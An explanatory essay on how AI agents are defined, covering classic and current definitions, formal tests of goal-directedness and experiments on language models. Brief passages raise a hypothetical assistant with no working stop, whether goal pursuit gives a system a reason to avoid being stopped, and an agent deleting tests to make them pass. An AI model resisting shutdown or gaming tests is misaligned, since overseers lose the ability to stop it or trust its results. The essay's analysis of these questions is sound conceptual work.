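# What makes an AI system an agent: goals, autonomy, tools, and the ability to stop and hand back control

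## What the word agent has meant, and the cases a definition must sort

An AI agent is, loosely, an AI system that chooses and takes several actions towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Programs that repair software, arrange travel or work through a queue of customer complaints are often called agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's use in computer science to a 1973 paper on programs built from many independent "actors". *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, dates the sharp rise in web searches for the term to November 2024. There is no agreed definition, and researchers, developers and regulators pick different properties, chiefly the pursuit of a goal, autonomy (the extent to which a system acts without a person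 directing or approving each step), the use of tools and control over the order of steps. A few add the ability to stop and return control to a person.

Microsoft and OpenAI currently define "agent" in ways that conflict over one product, Microsoft's "agents in SharePoint". SharePoint is a service for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. According to Microsoft's *Get started with agents in SharePoint*, these agents answer questions about any site or document library that the person asking has permission to see. Microsoft's *AI agents that help run your business* counts such systems as agents, describing a range from "simple prompt-and-response agents" to fully autonomous ones. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a guide for developers, has a stricter definition. If a chatbot-like system is just answering questions, the guide says, "you can't really call it an agent". The system must also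 connect to other systems and take action on the user's behalf.

A defender of Microsoft's label could reply that searching a document library is itself an action in another system, and OpenAI's own list of tools does include file search. So even the stricter definition leaves something open, namely whether looking something up counts as acting. (Microsoft scheduled upgrades to these agents for mid-November 2026. A version that edited or sent documents would pass OpenAI's test too.)

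### Model, system, tool and agent loop

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so developers add software that can. The system consists of the model and the software, tools and permissions around it. A tool is software that the model can call to fetch information or change something outside itself.

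Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, follows one small job from start to finish. A programmer types a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Then:

1. The system sends the model the request, together with standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model's output is a request to run the project's tests. The system runs them and passes the result back to the model: three failures.
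2. The model requests the contents of two files, the faulty code and its tests. The system returns them.
3. The model requests an edit to the code and another test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model produces plain text with no tool request in it, a short report that the bug is fixed. The system delivers the report and the run ends.

In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model picks an action, and the system carries it out and returns the result to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same design in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The system appends each tool result to the text it has already sent and queries the model again with the longer version, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends and control returns to the user when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. That message may be a finished answer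 or a question.

Nobody set the order of steps in the auth.ts job in advance. If the first test run had shown a missing package instead of three failures, the model could have requested something different next. In a workflow, by contrast, a developer sets the sequence beforehand, even if a model performs some of the steps.

The software around the model affects what happens as much as the model does. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have ended the auth.ts job before the edit. Developers can also approve some tools in advance, block others, or require a person's consent for every call. When the system refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

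The word agent fits the system better than the model, and most sources use it that way. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* calls an agent "an application". Microsoft's *Introduction to agents* lists the parts around the model, including instructions, knowledge sources, skills, and an orchestrator that coordinates the response. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system under the Act because it usually has some form of interface. Bolin uses the word more loosely, sometimes for the surrounding software alone. The same model can therefore be part of two systems, only one of which is an agent, and a single permission setting may be the only difference between them.

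### Sensing and acting

Computer scientists were defining agents long before anyone ran a language model in a loop. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the most widely taught definition. It counts as an agent anything that one can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and actuators to act on them. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program receives keystrokes and network packets and writes files.

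The mathematics behind this is short. Call what the agent takes in at one instant a percept. An agent's behaviour is then a function from histories of percepts to actions, which Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides drawn from the textbook, writes as

`f : P* → A`

where `P` is the set of possible percepts, `P*` the set of all finite sequences of them, and `A` the set of actions. Russell and Norvig call `f` the agent function and keep it apart from the agent program, the code that computes it on a real machine. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether there is dirt there, so it has four possible percepts. If the square is dirty it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. Written out as a table covering every history of up to ten percepts, that function has 1,398,100 rows. The program that computes it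 is a few lines long.

A thermostat fits this scheme without any stretching. Its percepts are temperature readings `p₁, p₂, …, pₙ`, its actions are switching the heating on or off, and its function is

`f(p₁, …, pₙ) = on if pₙ < s, and off otherwise`

where `s` is the temperature on the dial. Only the latest reading matters. But the definition puts no condition on `f` at all: the function need not use the history, serve a purpose or involve anything like choice. Any device with an input and an output has some such function. Roli's slides accordingly list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

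Russell and Norvig point out that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. The thermostat is therefore not a counterexample to their definition. The difficulty arises when people use the wording to classify systems, as they still do. The European Commission, for example, reports "broad agreement" that an AI agent must be able to take in input from its environment and execute actions that may affect it, but notes that the term has no legal definition.

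### Four properties

In their survey article *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) tried to set down what working researchers meant by "agent". They were not very troubled by the lack of agreement, since people could build useful things without agreeing on a definition, but they worried that the word might become a "noise" term if nobody discussed it.

They described a weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontroversial, with four properties. Autonomy means the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through a communication language. Reactivity means it perceives its environment and responds promptly to changes. Pro-activeness means it takes the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding to events.

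Pro-activeness decides many of the cases. A thermostat runs unattended and reacts promptly, but it doesn't initiate anything. It also lacks social ability, though that requirement seems to reflect the research of the time, much of which concerned groups of programs that bargained with one another. The article opens with an imagined air-traffic control failure in which the computers of neighbouring countries negotiate over who will handle which flights. A program that repairs code alone all night would qualify only because the definition of social ability includes communication with people. IEEE's *Intelligent agent*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, still presents the four properties as the standard definition.

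Wooldridge and Jennings also recorded a stronger notion, common within AI research, in which an agent is a system that people describe or build using mental concepts such as belief, intention and obligation. But people can describe almost anything this way. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who notes that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is useless because everyone already has a simpler mechanical account. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word for systems whose simplest consistent description needs mental terms, which excludes the light switch. This makes agency depend partly on the observer because, as they acknowledge, people need such descriptions less the more they know about a system. A program's user could therefore consider it an agent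 even if the engineer who wrote it does not.

### Ten definitions and a payroll program

A year later, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser asked whether each of ten definitions then in circulation would count an ordinary payroll program as an agent. Often they could not tell. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence", which might include payroll software that started itself on a certain day each month. Pattie Maes of MIT required a complex, dynamic environment and a set of goals, which did not clearly exclude a payroll program. They were also unsure whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would meet Wooldridge and Jennings's four criteria. Other definitions were too narrow. One required action "in the real world" and so excluded all software. Another, based on dialogue and negotiation, had almost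 nothing in common with the rest.

Their own definition has five parts. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, acts on it over time, acts in pursuit of its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects as the writer types might pass.

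A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because, all day, it switches on the heating, which warms the room and raises its next reading. They accepted this result as a consequence of having a definition ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes") and expected other researchers to add restrictions for narrower purposes.

Their argument that a payroll program is not an agent is weaker than it looks. Real payroll software keeps running totals for the tax year, so it reads in April what it wrote in March, which satisfies the feedback condition. Only the "over time" condition could then rule the program out, and a scheduled monthly run fits that condition poorly but does not clearly fail it.

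The body of their definition of an autonomous agent does not mention autonomy. They held that a system pursuing its own agenda is already acting autonomously, and gave the example of an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George says. Because it consults and obeys George out of its own drive, they counted it as autonomous, though they conceded that it was on the fuzzy edge of the concept. Many readers will object that an agent that can do nothing without George's word looks like the opposite of an autonomous one. A coding assistant that must ask before each command raises the same doubt in a milder form.

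### What a definition is for

Some of these disagreements are real, and others arise because people define the word for different purposes. One purpose is to report how people use it. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) does this by finding the features that existing definitions cite most often. Such a report can be accurate or inaccurate, and an accurate one has to reflect inconsistent usage. Darous notes that "conversational agent" in ordinary use covers everything from the simplest chatbot to systems connected to outside applications. Some bodies apply "agentic AI" to any agent-like system, while others apply it only to several coordinated agents.

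Researchers need a fixed meaning so that two teams can know they are studying the same thing. Bent describes two papers from a single AI conference, both about "agents". One linked several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trained agents by trial and error to play hide and seek. You can learn little about one kind from tests built for the other, which is part of Bent's case for redefining the term. A definition of this sort can be unhelpful but not false, and Franklin and Graesser offered theirs on that understanding.

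A legal definition determines who has duties. The EU's AI Act defines "AI system" for this purpose, and *AI know it when AI see it*, a note by the law firm Linklaters on the Commission's guidelines, reports that the term excludes basic data processing and systems based on predefined rules. That already excludes thermostats and payroll programs, so defining an agent as something that senses and acts causes fewer problems in EU law than it would in a textbook. Legal definitions also face a pressure that other definitions mostly don't, because companies can redesign or relabel products to lower their compliance costs.

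A property can enter a definition as a necessary condition, a sufficient condition or a typical feature. It is necessary if every agent has it, sufficient if everything with it is an agent, and typical if most agents have it but some do not. For Russell and Norvig, sensing and acting are together necessary and sufficient. The Commission makes them necessary ("must have the ability") but does not call them sufficient, and it treats containing a general-purpose model as only typical. Franklin and Graesser likewise thought that many agents are built for a special purpose but suspected that this was not essential. Confusing these categories leads to disputes that evidence cannot settle. For example, observing that agents usually use tools does not show that a system without tools is not an agent.

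### Seven cases

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition they surveyed was based on the examples its writer had in mind, and admitted that theirs was too. The sensible precaution is to choose the examples first and test every definition against the same set. These seven examples differ in the properties under dispute.

1. A thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature and off above it.
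2. A payroll program runs once a month, reads hours and pay rates, writes the payments and exits.
3. A scripted support bot takes customers through a fixed sequence of questions. A model performs one step, sorting the first message into one of several categories.
4. A chatbot with web search answers questions, and its model selects when to search and for what. It can read pages but change nothing outside the conversation.
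5. A supervised coding assistant runs the agent loop on a company's code, with an approval step (a point where the system must wait for a person's consent) before every command.
6. An overnight coding assistant has the same model and the same tools, but the programmer has approved all commands in advance, given it write access and gone home. A stop command works if anyone sends it.
7. An overnight assistant with no working stop is identical except that the stop command has no effect. The fault lies in the surrounding software. The model is not resisting anything.

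The web-search case raises the same question as the SharePoint dispute. Darous cites the French research institute Inria for the view that AI is agentic when it acts autonomously, not merely when it has access to information. By that standard, this chatbot would not count as an agent.

The older definitions sort the cases as follows. Franklin and Graesser judged the thermostat and the payroll program themselves, and the textbook's verdict on the thermostat comes from Roli's slides. The other verdicts come from applying each definition as worded.

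| Case | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Payroll program | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Scripted support bot | Agent | Not an agent | Probably an agent |
| Chatbot with web search | Agent | Doubtful | Probably an agent |
| Supervised coding assistant | Agent | Doubtful | Agent |
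| Overnight coding assistant | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Overnight assistant, no working stop | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The support bot surprisingly qualifies as an agent in the last column because a conversation is a feedback loop. The bot asks for an order number, and the customer's next message contains one. Any chatbot that keeps a conversation going affects its later input in this way, so a definition written to exclude ordinary programs includes chatbots that OpenAI excludes. Under Wooldridge and Jennings, the chatbot is doubtful because it takes little initiative beyond choosing its searches, and the supervised assistant is doubtful because a person intervenes directly at every command.

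The last two rows are the same in every column because none of these definitions depends on whether a person can stop the system. Franklin and Graesser wrote that some human can pull the plug, "but not always", and that users might be unable to recall programs that move about the internet. They noted this about certain agents but left it out of their definition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* comes close, listing among an agent's core characteristics the ability to halt when it fails and transfer control back to the user. However, that is a system stopping itself, which the overnight assistant might still do even though its stop command is broken.

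## Goal pursuit: when a system counts as having a goal

Wooldridge and Jennings required an agent to take the initiative towards a goal, and Franklin and Graesser required it to pursue its own agenda. Neither definition includes a test for whether a system has a goal. As a starting point, a system pursues a goal if it selects actions because they tend to bring about some outcome. This is hard to test because an observer can see the actions and the outcome, but not whether the system selected the actions because they tend to bring about that outcome.

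People who say that an AI system has a goal may be making any of three claims:

1. Someone gave the system the goal, for example by typing "fix the failing tests".
2. The goal predicts the behaviour. An observer who assumes that the system is trying to reach that outcome can guess what it will do next.
3. The system represents the goal internally. Something inside it stands for the outcome and helps to produce the actions.

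Each of these three claims can be true without the others. A programmer can assign a goal to software that ignores it. Nobody assigned a mouse the goal of finding cheese, but assuming it has that goal is a good way to predict its movements. For the coding assistant that repaired auth.ts, the first claim is certain and the second seems true, but a log of the job isn't enough to determine whether the third is true.

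### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known account of goals as a way to predict behaviour, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971). He calls a system intentional if people can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He later distinguished three strategies of prediction. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance relies on what its makers built it to do, as when expecting an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Only the intentional stance is practical against a chess program, because a player cannot trace the circuits but can predict that the program will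 take an undefended queen.

In a passage quoted in Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett holds that we can decide whether something is an intentional system on pragmatic grounds, without asking whether it really has beliefs. Stich infers that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behavior by assuming it will act rationally.

One objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting the system's behavior. The same objection applies to Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion of an agent. Someone who has never seen inside a thermostat could consider it an agent, while a heating engineer could consider it a mere mechanism.

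Dennett answers that the pattern is real, even though one can see it only by adopting the strategy. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists are right to take seriously because they are good abstractions. He contrasts these with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined but useless.

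This test deals with the suspicion that goals exist only in the observer's imagination, but it doesn't say how much predictive help is enough, and the thermostat still counts as having a goal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test, the "unity condition". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he points out that one can say the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65 and thought that closing the switch would get it there. An animal, by contrast, seeks food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. A physiological account is unlikely to find anything that these behaviours share with one another but not with the animal's other behaviour, so only the goal ties them together.

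By that standard, a thermostat doesn't count as having a goal, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. A coding assistant meets the standard much better, because running a test, reading a file and installing a missing package have little in common mechanically but all make sense as steps in fixing a program.

### Agent or device: a Bayesian comparison

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows some rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent selects outputs that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

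`P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)`

where `M_g` is the probability that an agent would have produced the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and `M_d` is the probability that a device would have, averaged over all the rules. Simple explanations can start with more weight. In the most general version, a rule that takes `ℓ` bits to write down gets weight `2^(−ℓ)`, so every extra bit halves it.

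Three of Dennett's examples compare describing a system by its goals with describing it mechanically. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path, while Newton's laws predict it. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple, so it is a borderline case. The last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can select strong moves without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically means listing an enormous number of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system that only reacts to the current position can still be much simpler to describe in terms of goals.

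Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method compared the probability that the triangle was a device, reacting only to the square in front of it and its own last move (24 possible situations), with the probability that it was an agent heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because a simple rule was unlikely to reach a balloon in such a difficult place. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device.

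Another path matters more for the philosophical question, because the result depended on what the observer assumed. The triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation strongly favoured an agent if the observer's model allowed agents to change goals, but leaned towards a device if it did not. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. Their method does require observers to write down their assumptions, so two people who disagree can find out where they differ.

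### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems with this approach. First, if a system makes a single choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it. Second, the method considers only what the system actually does, so it could attribute the goal of stopping water to a rock that just happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

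"Discovering Agents" proposes checking what a system would do in other circumstances. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their small example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability `p` and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability `q` and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

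`pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)`

because it either goes right and finds the cheese there, or slips left and finds it there. Kenton and colleagues start with `p = 0.75` and `q = 0.9`. Changing one number at a time gives:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

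In the last row the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, so a mouse that wants the cheese on the right should choose left and slide. If the mouse switches its choice in both altered worlds, it passes the test. It first has to find out about the change, for example by going through the grid many times. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do just as well in the first world but would fail to switch.

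The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If an experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effect in the model that could explain why the mouse responds to it, so the method labels it as the goal.

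If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, then on a cold day the thermostat would still switch it on and leave it on as the room got colder. The thermostat does not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent on its own. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error with rewards, as an agent. The finished policy generally is not one, because it no longer changes.

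They see it as an insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This makes a product harder to classify, because whether it counts as having a goal depends partly on what made it.

Language models make the distinction harder to apply. The weights of the model inside a coding assistant normally stay fixed while it works, which suggests that the assistant is not an agent by itself. But if the programmer added a line to the overnight assistant's instructions saying that the command that used to run the tests now deletes them, a capable model would very probably stop using that command. Kenton and colleagues say that humans can easily be told of such changes in ordinary language, and so can the assistant. Someone could object that the model still computes the same function on a different input. The same might be true of a person who is told of the change,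 at least over the course of an afternoon, so the objection seems to rule out people as agents too. On this reading, the assistant is an agent even without its training process.

### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

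To predict anything, one needs to know how a creature with the goal would behave, and competent and clumsy creatures behave differently. So they consider every level of competence. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids building in assumptions beyond the goal itself. (Randomness here is entropy, so they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.) For a single decision the predicted behaviour is

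`P_β(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)`

where utility is a numerical score for how well an outcome meets the goal. At `β = 0` the creature acts at random, and as `β` grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The measure is then

`MEG = max over β of E[ log P_β(action) − log(1/n) ]`

where `n` is the number of available actions and `E` is the average over what the system actually does.

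Their worked example is a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses `β = log 2`, which gives exactly 80%. The score, in natural logarithms, is

`0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19`

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

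They also tested policies in a grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area, a perfect policy's score for that target fell. When almost any route succeeds, reaching the target is weak evidence that the system was aiming for it.

The score's main weakness is that it depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model with respect to its own text would not be very insightful. A coding assistant would have to be scored on something outside the text, such as whether the tests pass. If the investigator doesn't measure the outcome that the system actually pursues, the score will be misleadingly low.

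Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take this much further. Some of their counterexamples are systems that cannot influence the result, such as a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. These do little to undermine MEG, which is zero whenever a system has no effect on the outcome. Their more serious objection is that the observed behaviour may fit several goals that differ in detail. For example, the mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want the cheese only if it can eat it today, or even if it has to wait until tomorrow. They also argue that the mathematics becomes intractable with two mice that each have to reason about what the other will do. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

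The problem of detail arises in software. "Make the tests pass" and "repair the bug" predict the same steps until deleting a test becomes the easier option. One can partly address this by setting up a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions and seeing what happens, much as Kenton and colleagues do with the ice. Further distinctions will always remain, so a goal attribution holds only down to a certain level of detail. It should state that level, but this limit is only a weak reason to give up on attributing goals.

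### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument about all of agency, including goals. They divide a definition drawn largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) into four conditions and argue that each one requires a choice that facts about the system do not determine.

1. An agent must be an individual with a boundary. But people can draw the boundary in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. In a learning program, the random-number generator can fall on either side.
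2. An agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not really do anything. Whether an analysis finds an agent depends, however, on which causal variables it includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method.
3. An agent must have a goal. But every system with outputs behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal "set it to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour at all, since it makes every action equally good. So one needs a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals.
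4. An agent must adapt its behaviour to its inputs. A fixed rule adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, and fails to adapt in the sense that the rule stays the same. One has to decide which kind of change counts.

Since agency requires all four, they conclude that any measurement of it is relative to these choices, which together they call a reference frame.

The premises are hard to fault, and the fourth matches the dispute about whether a coding assistant with fixed weights can adapt. The weak point is Abel and colleagues' description of the choices as "arbitrary". Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed, and one frame is plainly more convenient for most purposes. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. By that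 standard, a frame that gives a rock a goal is a bad one, because the goal predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict. Reasonable frames will also often agree. An overnight coding assistant selects steps that serve the repair whether or not its boundary includes the permission settings. For the thermostat, however, the choice of frame does change the answer. Abel and colleagues describe their claims as purely philosophical for now and leave a formal proof to later work.

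### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently begun to test language models for goal-directedness directly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start from the complaint that most measures confuse wanting with ability. A model that fails may be trying as hard as it can. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

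`GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full capability − random score)`

In an illustrative case where random building gives a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would give a 17 cm one, a model that builds a 16 cm tower has a goal-directedness of 0.5. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

To estimate a model's full capability, the researchers split a task into parts and tested each part alone. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error, typically 10% of the block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height on its own, then used those errors to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers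 of nearly equal height, and carrying out such a plan while the environment randomly altered a fifth of the actions and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not make full use of its abilities.

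All of these models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the method should still apply to them. It tests only how well a model pursues goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal instead. A low score shows that the model pursued the assigned goal weakly, but doesn't show that it has no goals.

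In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both a model's behaviour and its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, move one step at a time through a fully visible grid to a goal square. It made the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right.

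Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a tendency that nobody in the experiment had assigned interfered with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

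The internal evidence came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs). From activations recorded before the model began its reasoning, a probe could identify the contents of about 75% of squares, and it placed the goal, on average, less than two steps from its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the map decoded by the probe. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been competent pursuit of it using an inaccurate map. Another probe, reading activations recorded after the reasoning, predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

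This is the best evidence here that a system represents its goal, but it is incomplete. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to match a grid with the agent or the goal somewhere else, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They describe the causal link as an open problem. The model may also represent where the goal square is without representing it as the place to reach, since a model that only had to describe the grid might well have the same map.

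### Assigned goals and a system's own goals

A stricter view in philosophy is that an agent needs goals or norms of its own. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition is one example. In one version of this view, a goal is a system's own when meeting it helps the system maintain itself. A bacterium that fails to find sugar starves, so finding sugar is good for the bacterium whatever anyone thinks about it. A coding assistant that fails to repair a bug carries on as before, so it has failed only by the programmer's standard.

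Other philosophers require more sophisticated abilities. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites Harry Frankfurt's emphasis on reflecting on one's own motives, and Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that responsible agents recognise reasons and respond to them. It treats thermostats and cells as agents only in a broad and metaphorical sense. Everitt and colleagues cite Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) for the weaker claim that goal-directedness is a key component of agency. This claim does not specify whose goal it has to be.

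If agency requires self-maintenance, none of the seven test cases is an agent, because users or designers assigned all of the systems' goals and no system has to achieve its goals to keep existing. "AI agent" would then be a loose term, like "computer virus".

There are two good objections to excluding systems whose goals are assigned. First, an employee who spends the day on tasks set by a manager is still an agent. Defenders of the exclusion can answer that the employee does those tasks because of further goals, such as earning a living. But a language model may have something similar. Developers often train models to be helpful, and that tendency persists from one user to the next, much like the sole drive of Franklin and Graesser's agent that does whatever George says. Second, evolution gave the bacterium its tendencies, so having a goal that came from outside cannot be enough to disqualify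 a system.

That leaves self-maintenance itself as the criterion. It is clear, and it may matter for questions about what can go well or badly for a system, but it seems closer to a test for life than for goal pursuit. An assistant that deletes the wrong files overnight does the same damage whether the goal was its own or the programmer's. For a definition of AI agents, an assigned goal should be enough, provided that the system actually selects its actions to serve it. (Whether pursuing a goal gives a system a reason to avoid being stopped is a further question, and it arises for assigned goals too.)

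The table applies the three looser standards to the test cases. The verdicts on the thermostat come from Orseau and colleagues and from Kenton and colleagues, and the rest apply their ideas to the other cases.

| Case | Who assigned the goal | Does a goal predict it better than a simple rule? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | User, by setting the dial | About equally well | No, unless one includes its designers |
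| Payroll program | Designer | No | No |
| Scripted support bot | Designer | No | No |
| Chatbot with web search | User | Probably | Probably, if told |
| All three coding assistants | User | Yes | Very probably, if told |

The support bot probably counted as an agent for Franklin and Graesser, but it doesn't count as having a goal here because nearly everything it does can be predicted from its script. The chatbot still counts because it chooses searches that help answer the question. The three coding assistants share a row because their differences don't affect the goal. Requiring approval before each command changes who makes the final decision, but the model still proposes the command because it helps with the repair.

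## Autonomy: acting without step-by-step direction

The two working coding assistants have the same model, the same tools and the same goal, yet most people would call the overnight one more autonomous. The only difference is that its programmer consented to every command in advance. Acting without approval is one of at least four things that writers on AI call autonomy:

1. A system acts without approval if its actions take effect without a person consenting to each one.
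2. It chooses the means if a person sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it.
3. It chooses the goal if nobody gave it the outcome it is trying to bring about.
4. It runs without upkeep if it keeps working for a long time without people supplying, repairing or correcting it.

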